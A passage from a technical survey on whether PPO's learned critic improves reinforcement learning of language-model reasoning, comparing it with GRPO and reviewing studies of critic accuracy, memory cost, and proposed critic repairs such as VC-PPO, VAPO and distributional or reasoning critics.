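In the middle two rows, replacing the trained critic with a single running average raised the win rate by 0.3 to 3 points, so the critic gave no measurable benefit. The large gap between PPO and the other methods is harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, which suggests that this PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have avoided. The answers were also far shorter than a reasoning model's, so the experiment could not show what a critic might add over thousands of tokens.

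### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek introduced GRPO the same month in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and gave two reasons for dropping the critic. First, the critic is typically another model about the size of the policy, so it adds memory and compute. Second, the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. DeepSeek added that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

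Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems. A learned reward model scored the answers, even though the problems had definite solutions. The original argument for GRPO did not depend on answers being easy to check, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, describes the method as introduced for math with verifiable rewards.

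DeepSeek then used GRPO for its general-purpose models V2 and V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In January 2025 it released R1-Zero and R1, and this time the reward for reasoning problems came from rule-based checks of the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls GRPO the most popular reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning tasks and attributes its popularity to R1's success.

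### How PPO compared with GRPO in DeepSeek's own test

In 2025, DeepSeek published a direct comparison of PPO and GRPO in the supplement to its Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It used each algorithm to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them per token, on the MATH task. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO code, but came close to it with λ = 1. DeepSeek concluded that a well-tuned PPO can perform comparably, but that the tuning and the extra network make it less practical for large models.

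PPO did well only at λ = 1, where it relied on the critic least and used it only as a baseline. At λ = 0.95, the critic supplies almost all of the training signal for the early tokens of a long answer. Poor forecasts from the critic would explain this result. However, the comparison covers one fairly small model and one task, and it doesn't show how PPO would do at 0.95 with a better critic.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a separate project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable.

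DeepSeek also suggested that critics do poorly because reasoning models often revise what they have written, and an early passage is a weak guide to the outcome if the model may later change or contradict it.

Revision makes a critic harder to train and less useful, but the value it estimates is still meaningful, as the 17 × 6 multiplication example shows. After "60 +", the policy had a value of 0.60 and wrote a wrong number one time in three, after which it never recovered. Suppose it now corrects that error four times in five. The value after a wrong number rises from 0 to 0.80, and the value before that step rises to about 0.87. A wrong number therefore lowers the value by 0.07 instead of 0.60. The critic has to detect this much smaller difference and predict how often the policy corrects its own errors, which keeps changing during training.

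*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report from Moonshot, another Chinese company, describes a method that uses no value network and instead subtracts the mean reward of several sampled answers from each answer's reward. Moonshot left out the value network partly for efficiency and partly because it questioned whether even a perfect critic would help exploration. It hypothesized that such a critic would give a mistaken step a negative advantage, whereas a model learning to reason at length should try such steps and practice recovering from them. If only the final answer counts, a response that goes wrong and recovers gets full credit.

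This hypothesis is weaker than it looks, at least for an ordinary policy gradient, because the choice of baseline does not affect the average update. Over many samples, training with a group average therefore discourages a step that lowers the chance of success just as strongly as training with a perfect critic. The critic would also credit a recovery from that step at the token where it happens.

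### What a critic costs in memory and compute

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer at 112 GB. This is the usual 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. The policy needs the same amount. A frozen model of this size takes about 14 GB, since only its weights are stored.

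A human-feedback run with a policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference model therefore needs about 252 GB, not counting memory for activations and text generation. Removing the critic saves 44%. A reasoning run with a rule-based checker and no reference model holds only the policy and the critic, so removing the critic saves half. This agrees with the estimate in *What Broke & Why* that GRPO frees close to half of a run's memory. For DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, a critic of equal size would take about 10.7 terabytes at the same memory per parameter.

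A critic can be much smaller than the policy. At 16 bytes per parameter, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter critic would add only about 3% to the memory needed to train its 175-billion-parameter policy. Memory is therefore a strong argument only against full-size critics, unless small ones predict much worse.

The critic adds relatively little computing time, because generating the sampled answers usually takes far longer than running or updating the critic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the extra work as one forward pass over each answer and a backward pass to update the critic. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes the overhead of parameter updates as negligible compared with that of generation.

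GRPO needs several answers per prompt, but this adds less computation than it seems, because PPO training can also use several. Hu and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt for PPO, the same number that DeepSeek had used for GRPO.

Training a critic also takes engineering effort. Developers have to choose its learning rate and initial weights, and set λ to suit its accuracy. If a run fails, they must work out whether the policy or the critic is at fault. There is no figure for this extra work, but for a small team it may have mattered as much as the memory.

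### Checkable rewards made sampling cheap

A group average is useful only if scoring the whole group is feasible. Math answers are easy to score. The checker that Hu and colleagues used extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0, so no reward model has to occupy a GPU. Checking can still take time, especially when it requires running code, so DeepSeek's system runs the checks during other stages of training.

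When scoring an answer takes little compute, it is also possible to estimate values partway through it without a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models using Monte Carlo estimates from nine continuations after each reasoning step. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, and the smaller one in a third of the time. Training without a critic therefore doesn't require giving up value estimates.

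Sampling takes far more compute for agents, which use tools over many turns. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so a group of eight would use about a million tokens. A wrong tool call on the third turn would also get the same advantage as dozens of sound actions after it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends GRPO for such tasks, on the grounds that estimating value across tool calls is intractable. Other work has returned to the critic itself, including *Le Critique* (2026) and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026).

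### Which published models use a critic?

Critic-free training spread beyond DeepSeek. Motif Technologies used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. *RynnBrain* (2026), a report on open models for robots and other embodied systems, cites lower memory use and simpler training as the advantages of GRPO.

Some open projects kept PPO. *ChatR1* (2025), a system that searches for information during a conversation, was trained with PPO because earlier work had found it more stable than GRPO. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) also lists VC-PPO and VAPO, which change how PPO trains and uses its critic on long answers.

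| Model | Year | Method | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO | yes |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | 2024 | GRPO | no |
| DeepSeek-V2 and V3 | 2024 | GRPO | no |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | 2025 | GRPO | no |
| Kimi k1.5 | 2025 | policy mirror descent, mean-reward baseline | no |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | PPO, λ = 1 | yes |
| ChatR1 | 2025 | PPO, λ = 1 | yes |
| Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning | 2025 | GSPO | no |
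| RynnBrain | 2026 | GRPO | no |

Open-Reasoner-Zero is the clearest evidence that reasoning training can work with a critic. Hu and colleagues at StepFun and Tsinghua University started the policy and a separate critic from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each batch of answers, they updated the policy once and the critic 12 times. The trained model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and 55.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to the same base model and scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0% on the same tests.

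Hu and colleagues needed a tenth as many training steps, but the projects also differed in their data and settings, so the critic may not be the reason. The scores are too close to show that either algorithm is better. Both 2025 PPO projects in the table set λ to 1, so their critics served only as baselines.

Developers' stated reasons for dropping the critic concern the memory and compute that training uses and how well it works, not whether a critic would be useful for inspecting a model. With λ = 1, PPO can perform well even if the critic's forecasts in the middle of an answer are poor, but those are the forecasts a researcher would want to examine. A developer could train a critic alongside GRPO, on answers the run generates anyway, without letting it influence the policy. The $V_0$ paper did this to obtain a value model for comparison. The extra critic uses memory and compute without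 improving benchmark scores, so a developer who cares only about performance has no reason to train one.

This history covers only what companies and researchers have published. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* notes that practical recipes for this kind of training are rarely documented in detail, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not disclose how they train their leading models. Some of those models may well have been trained with critics, in which case the value readout exists but outsiders cannot examine it.

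## How accurate are learned critics on long reasoning?

PPO's better results at λ = 1 suggest, indirectly, that critics forecast poorly in the middle of an answer. A direct test compares the critic's forecast at a prefix with the success rate of many continuations sampled from that prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this test in the VinePPO paper (ICML 2025). Later studies ran similar tests on newer models and longer answers.

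### Checking a critic against 256 continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Answers had at most 1,024 tokens and earned a reward of 1 or 0. The team searched over the reference penalty, batch size, λ and other settings before choosing λ = 1, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results below.

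They divided each answer into reasoning steps, roughly a line or a clause each, and measured the value after every step by sampling 256 continuations. The standard error of each measurement is at most 0.03. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, few of the critic's forecasts were within 0.05 of the measured value at first, but the share gradually rose to 65%. Estimates from only nine continuations were that close 70% to 90% of the time throughout training.

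That hit rate is surprisingly high for nine samples. If the true value is exactly 0.5, a nine-sample estimate can never be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where nine continuations usually have the same outcome. Even in these easy cases, the critic often predicted high values for prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values for prefixes from which it almost always did.

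In a second test, Kazemnejad and colleagues checked whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and checked whether the step with the highest forecast also had the highest measured value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, whereas the nine-sample estimates identified the best step with high accuracy.

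The critic's error also grew as the answer progressed, even though less remains to be predicted near the end. The error of the nine-sample estimates shrank, as expected. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic's error grew because it memorizes, and early steps resemble ones it has trained on while later steps vary more from answer to answer.

### What accurate values added to training

VinePPO puts the sampling estimator in the critic's place. After each reasoning step of a training answer, the program samples $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from the current policy and averages their rewards. The advantage of a step is the change in this average:

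$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t)$$

Here $t$ counts steps, and every token in a step gets the step's advantage. The value after the final step is zero because the reward has already been received. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and a larger $K$ makes it less noisy.

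In one published example, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The model proposed finding $f(x)$ at $x = 4$, when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step received an advantage of −0.6. The later steps received 0 because the solution was already going to be wrong.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth as many updates for the smaller model and just over a third as many for the larger one, so it took less time overall even though each iteration was slower. At the same training accuracy, models trained with VinePPO did better on new problems. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the smaller model's results each time. When the team raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which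 makes answers more varied, PPO diverged and VinePPO learned faster.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gains to better value estimates, since they changed no other setting. But VinePPO also uses the estimates differently. With λ = 1, each token's update in PPO still includes the randomness of everything sampled afterwards. VinePPO subtracts one value from the next, which removes most of that randomness. The gain therefore shows how much reliable step values help training, but it doesn't show that PPO's inaccurate baseline was doing harm.

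### How a critic can score well without ranking steps

The same critics looked healthy by a standard measure. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculated their explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (v_g - \hat v_g)^2}{\sum_g (v_g - \bar v)^2}$$

where $v_g$ is a measured value, $\hat v_g$ the critic's forecast, and $\bar v$ the mean of the measured values. It lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and they took this as a sign that the critics were well trained. How can such a critic be nearly useless for comparing steps?

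Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. At every token, a critic outputs the prompt's success rate, 0.1 or 0.9, regardless of the answer. Half of all answers are right, so the variance of the rewards is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance around the critic's forecasts is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both kinds of prompt. The critic therefore explains 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 of the variance in rewards. But it gives all five candidate steps the same forecast, so it cannot rank them.

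Measuring against sampled values, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, is even kinder to this critic. At the prompt its forecast equals the true value, and the explained variance is 1. As the answer proceeds, the true values drift towards 0 or 1, and at the end they equal the rewards, which brings the figure down to 0.64. In general it is

$$\text{EV} = \frac{0.16}{0.16 + w}$$

where 0.16 is the variance between prompts and $w$ is the average variance among prefixes of the same prompt. With $w = 0.04$ the result is 0.8, in the middle of the reported range. The error of this critic also grows along the answer, as the real critic's did, and no memorization is involved. None of this proves that the real critics used only the prompt, but a critic that did little more than separate easy prompts from hard ones could have produced all of these results.

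More direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, a September 2026 study of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 17,000 competition problems. Values estimated by sampling often changed sharply between neighboring points in an answer, while the critic's forecasts barely changed. During training, the critic's average forecast for an answer got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its forecasts varied less and less within each answer, an effect the paper calls value flattening.

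It traces part of the cause to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, every token of an answer has the same training target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the forecast at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average forecast over the $T$ tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the answer, but a critic can still lower its expected error by changing its forecast at the right tokens. In the 17 × 6 example, the value after "60 +" is 0.60, and it becomes 0.90 if the policy writes "42" and 0 if it writes a wrong number. After this step, a critic that stays at 0.60 has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that follows the change has an error of only ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.06. A critic that has not yet learned which tokens matter does better to keep its forecast flat,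 and it has to learn which ones matter from a single right-or-wrong result per answer.

The paper's other explanation is that neighboring prefixes differ by one token, so their hidden states are nearly the same. An update that raises the forecast at one token also raises it at nearby tokens. Flattening also appeared outside language models, in FrozenLake, a maze game where the agent sometimes slips. As the researchers enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate.

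### Does the forecast move in the right direction?

*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses a less demanding test, which checks only whether the critic's forecast rises and falls with the value. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on math problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At each of five checkpoints, they took 512 answers to 64 training prompts, stopped each answer at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from every point to estimate the value there. The critic predicted the direction of change between neighboring points correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

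In one answer, the model wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0". The sampled success rate fell by 0.99 across that step, while the critic's forecast rose by 0.04.

Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. The difference between two 128-sample estimates has a standard error of up to 0.06, so the measured sign of a small change is close to random, and even a perfect critic would often disagree with it. But noise cannot explain all of the disagreement. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and kept only changes larger than one standard error, and a standard critic still got just 51.2% of the directions right. The measuring points were up to 800 tokens apart, so the test does not cover changes that reverse between two points.

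*SPPO* (2026) reports a similar result for ten randomly chosen math problems. The critic's curves for right and wrong answers overlap until the last few tokens. In the other two studies, the sampled values often change sharply much earlier, which makes it less plausible that the curves overlap because the outcome really was open until the end.

TPPO's remedy starts from Bayes' rule. At a state with value $V$, the odds of success are $V/(1-V)$. Each new token multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

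$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{right})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}$$

In the multiplication example, every right answer continues "60 +" with "42", and so does one wrong answer in six. Writing "42" therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by 6, from 1.5 to 9, which raises the value from 0.60 to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the same final rewards as an ordinary critic.

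With the policy fixed, this critic got 53.9% of the larger changes right, which is still close to guessing, while a standard critic trained with the same loss got 51.1%. The effect on the policy was much larger. The policy trained with this critic averaged 45.9% on seven math benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO.

Some of that gain may come from TPPO keeping its forecasts between 0 and 1, rather than from better tracking. Wang and colleagues also report that, from the second checkpoint on, the signs of TPPO's advantages matched a sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. But with λ = 1, the advantage is the reward minus the forecast, so if the forecast is between 0 and 1, the sign depends only on whether the answer was right. An ordinary critic's forecasts can fall outside that range, so the bound could account for much of the improvement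 in signs. In their ablation, an ordinary critic with bounded forecasts improved on PPO but stayed below TPPO, which suggests that the running sum also helped.

### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

An inaccurate critic does the most damage when λ is below 1. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied such a failure by training Qwen2.5-32B on contest problems with the usual PPO settings (a λ of 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model). Responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for early tokens than for later ones.

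They blame the critic's starting point. A reward model's untrained outputs before the end-of-text token tend to be lower the earlier they come, because the answer is less complete there. When this network becomes a critic, its forecast climbs along the answer even if the chance of success stays the same, and PPO treats each small climb as an achievement. If the forecast rises by 0.001 per token, a token far from the end collects

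$$0.001 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.001}{1 - 0.95} = 0.02$$

whatever it contributes to the answer. Tokens close to the end collect fewer terms. According to Yuan and colleagues, this tilt in favor of early tokens is what shortened the answers.

With λ = 0.95, training does little to correct a critic's bad starting point at the early tokens of a long answer. In this set-up, the critic's training target is the advantage estimate plus its own earlier forecast, $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, instead of the plain return. The final reward's weight in this target shrinks with distance from the end of the answer, as it does in the policy's updates. At 100 tokens from the end, the weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and the critic's own forecasts for later tokens make up the other 99.4%.

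Their method, VC-PPO, changes both. Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the actual returns. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps λ = 1, so the outcome reaches every token at full weight, while the policy may use a lower λ to reduce noise. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems with an 8,000-token context.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
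|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The third row is harder to interpret than it looks. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1, and accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The 29.4% matches the figure in the table, so the row without separate values probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy, and no row isolates the benefit of a higher λ for the critic.

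The length of the critic's pretraining also affected accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspects overfitting in the longest run.

The results for the policy's λ are the best sign in these experiments that a critic's forecasts in the middle of an answer can be useful. The critic serves only as a baseline at λ = 1, while at 0.99 its forecasts over the next hundred or so tokens supply much of the training signal. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher at 0.99. Both DeepSeek and Hu and colleagues had found that PPO did better at 1 than at 0.95, but they had not pretrained their critics in this way. With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, although GRPO was slightly ahead on the science test GPQA. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the critic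 with sampled values, so its accuracy after these repairs is unknown.

### When a critic adds noise

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive a condition for when a critic is worse than no critic. They measure explained variance against rewards and break it down as follows:

$$\text{EV} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{value}} - \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}} + \sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

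Here $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is the variance of the true values across states, $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the critic's errors, and $\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}$ is the variance from the policy's later sampling. If the errors vary more than the values, the explained variance is negative, and subtracting the critic's forecast makes the advantages noisier than subtracting a constant would.

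In the example with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the variance of the values is 0.16, the variance due to luck is 0.09 and the critic's error at the prompt is 0. The explained variance is again 0.64, which is the highest that any forecast made at the prompt could achieve. A modest explained variance can therefore result from an unpredictable policy rather than a poor critic.

The zero point depends on which answers are scored. The critic in this example scores 0.64 over a mixed batch but exactly 0 over answers to a single prompt, and GRPO's group mean would provide the same baseline without a network. Pan and colleagues' training method calculates the score separately for each prompt's group of answers, which makes it a fair comparison with GRPO. The method uses the critic's forecasts as the baseline if the score is positive and the group mean otherwise.

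When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, the new critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for roughly the first 150 of 500 steps. During that period, the gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. Replacing the critic's forecasts with the batch mean for the first 50 steps made learning faster and steadier, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand.

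Another experiment added random noise to the outputs of a finished critic on FrozenLake and continued training. Performance fell as the noise grew and collapsed when its standard deviation reached 10. This confirms that a bad enough critic does harm, but the values averaged only about 0.5, so noise that large far exceeds a real critic's errors. Real errors are also systematic, as the flat forecasts show, whereas the added noise was independent.

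The main experiment covered four tasks, including WebShop, in which the model shops on a simulated website. The table gives the best success rate on 32 test problems with 16 attempts at each.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition math | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

With only 32 problems per task, the differences on math are too small to mean much. On the games, PPO did two to three times as well as GRPO, so a learned critic was clearly worth having there. An episode in these games has at most ten moves, and moving into a hole or pushing a box into a corner visibly changes the chance of success. Such changes may be much easier for a critic to detect than an error in the middle of a proof.

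### Which critics do these results cover?

The studies that compared critics with sampled values all used math problems with right-or-wrong rewards and policies of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The longest answers were 1,024 tokens in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests and 8,192 in Wang and colleagues', both well below DeepSeek-R1's average length on contest problems. Yuan and colleagues used a larger model but judged its critic by the policy's scores. None of these studies checked a critic that predicts a reward model's score for ordinary conversation, where tone or format might make the score predictable early in the response.

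*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a critic for agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. After training on 1,280 retail conversations, the critic explained 41% of the variance in rewards on new conversations from the same retail scenarios. It also explained 28% on airline scenarios, which it had never seen, so it had learned something that carries over to new tasks. But a critic can explain some of the variance just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, so we cannot tell from these figures whether it could find the turn at which a conversation went wrong.

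Other ways of estimating value have done better than PPO's critic. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports significantly more accurate estimates from its two methods. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad proofs and replaced the final reward with a critic's estimates on problems where the critic's recent error was small. When the critic evaluated chunks of 10,000 tokens, the model passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, progress stalled earlier, so even this critic was more useful for evaluating long stretches of reasoning than short ones.

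## Can better training repair the critic?

PPO's critics start with poor value estimates, learn partly from their own estimates, barely change them over the course of an answer, and take up as much memory as the policy. Since 2025, researchers have proposed a repair for each of these faults, and several of the repaired critics train better policies than GRPO in their developers' tests. Fewer studies check whether the estimates became accurate, and the gains in accuracy are smaller.

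### Pretraining and a λ that depends on length

*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, keeps VC-PPO's critic pretraining and its separate λ values for the critic and the policy. Its own addition is a rule for the policy's λ. A fixed value of 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO instead uses

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The policy's updates then look ahead over about 5% of the answer, which is 500 tokens in an answer of 10,000. At any length, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's update. Here that is $e^{-20}$, or two parts in a billion, so the early tokens learn almost entirely from changes in the critic's forecast. It is hard to see how this could work if the forecasts in the middle of an answer were worthless.

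It did work on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with single changes removed.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Without a separate λ for the critic | 33% |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Without one of four other changes | 46–55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

DAPO, which has no critic, reached 50% on the same base model, ten points below VAPO. Part of that gap comes from a loss term in VAPO that makes the policy imitate its own correct answers. Without that term, VAPO scored 54%. VAPO also samples 16 answers per prompt, so it uses compute for the groups as well as the critic.

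The best λ may be very close to 1. In an experiment in *Le Critique*, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, a λ of 0.99989 gave clearly higher rewards than a λ of 1. DeepSeek compared 0.95 with 1, so it could not have detected this difference.

### Smaller critics

At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic the same size as a 14-billion-parameter policy needs 224 GB, while two 1.7-billion-parameter critics need 54 GB together. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such small critics are good enough.

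A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved policies of up to 8 billion parameters, but less than a full-size critic did. Averaging the forecasts of two small critics hardly helped at first. The forecasts were nearly identical because both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same answers. Liu and colleagues then trained both critics on every prompt but gave each one different answers, and the average of their forecasts became more useful.

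This arrangement improved performance over ordinary PPO by about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy. It also reduced peak memory by 20% and shortened each training step by about 20 seconds.

The second critic also provides a measure of disagreement. The method ignores the advantages at tokens where the two forecasts are closest, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. In a run that reused each batch several times, ignoring the 20% of tokens where the forecasts were closest raised accuracy by about 6 points. A researcher inspecting a model could treat strong disagreement as a warning that a forecast is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable, since two critics whose forecasts have both become flat would agree at every token.

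### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only the critic's output layer and loss. It divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, and the critic assigns a probability to each. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, which spreads some probability to neighboring bins. PPO then receives the mean of the predicted distribution,

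$$V(s) = \sum_i p_i(s)\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the center of bin $i$ and $p_i(s)$ its probability.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 15.9% to 18.7%, compared with 16.0% for DAPO. Classification alone did not raise accuracy, which was 15.5% for a critic with only two bins and 14.9% for one with 101 bins but no smoothing.

The study also tested the forecasts on AIME 2024, using 7,680 prefixes with 256 continuations each. One measure was expected calibration error, which groups forecasts of similar size and averages the gap between each group's mean forecast and its actual success rate. The new critic reduced this error by 18%, but it was still 0.21, or about 21 percentage points. The largest improvement came at prefixes with a success rate below one half, where the ordinary critic was much too optimistic.

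*Start Classifying* counts the new critic's symmetric advantages as a further improvement. With the ordinary critic, the average advantage was +0.23 for right answers and −0.60 for wrong ones. With the new critic it was about +0.46 and −0.46. These runs used λ = 1, so the advantage is the reward minus the forecast, which lets us work out the forecasts. The ordinary critic's forecast averaged 0.77 in right answers and 0.60 in wrong ones, and the new critic's averaged 0.54 and 0.46. The new critic's forecasts were lower, but they separated right answers from wrong ones by only 0.08, about half as much as before, and finding where an answer went wrong requires that separation. Symmetry also doesn't show that a critic is accurate, because an accurate critic's advantages average to zero and so have equal sizes for right and wrong answers only if about half of the answers are right.

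### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic does the same amount of computation at every prefix. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, suspect this is too little. They cite a theoretical result that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some decision problems have value functions that no fixed-depth network can compute, however wide it is. A network that first writes out intermediate steps can compute them. The result concerns specially constructed problems, and values in ordinary math problems may be easier to compute.

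Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to its values, repeating the fit ten times for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and the error varied widely between repetitions. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues could use small critics with little loss of performance, and it suggests that a bigger critic of the same design would not be a better value readout.

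Their alternative is a language model that writes a short analysis and then a score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10 to get the value. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent average success rate. The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2$$

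where $R$ is the outcome of the policy's answer and $\hat v$ the critic's forecast. On average this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the probability of success.

The table compares this critic with an ordinary one on sampled values. In the ranking tests, the critic had to pick the best of several possible next passages.

| Test | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
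| Squared error, same kind of problems as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 | |
| Squared error, MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 | |
| Squared error, GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | |
| Best of 2 passages found | 60% | 71% | 50% |
| Best of 4 passages found | 39% | 49% | 25% |
| Best of 8 passages found | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |

The gains are largest on unfamiliar problems, so this critic relies less on patterns specific to its training set, but it is still imprecise. Its squared error of 0.053 means it is typically off by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fails to pick the best of eight passages two times out of three.

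The policy trained with it averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO.

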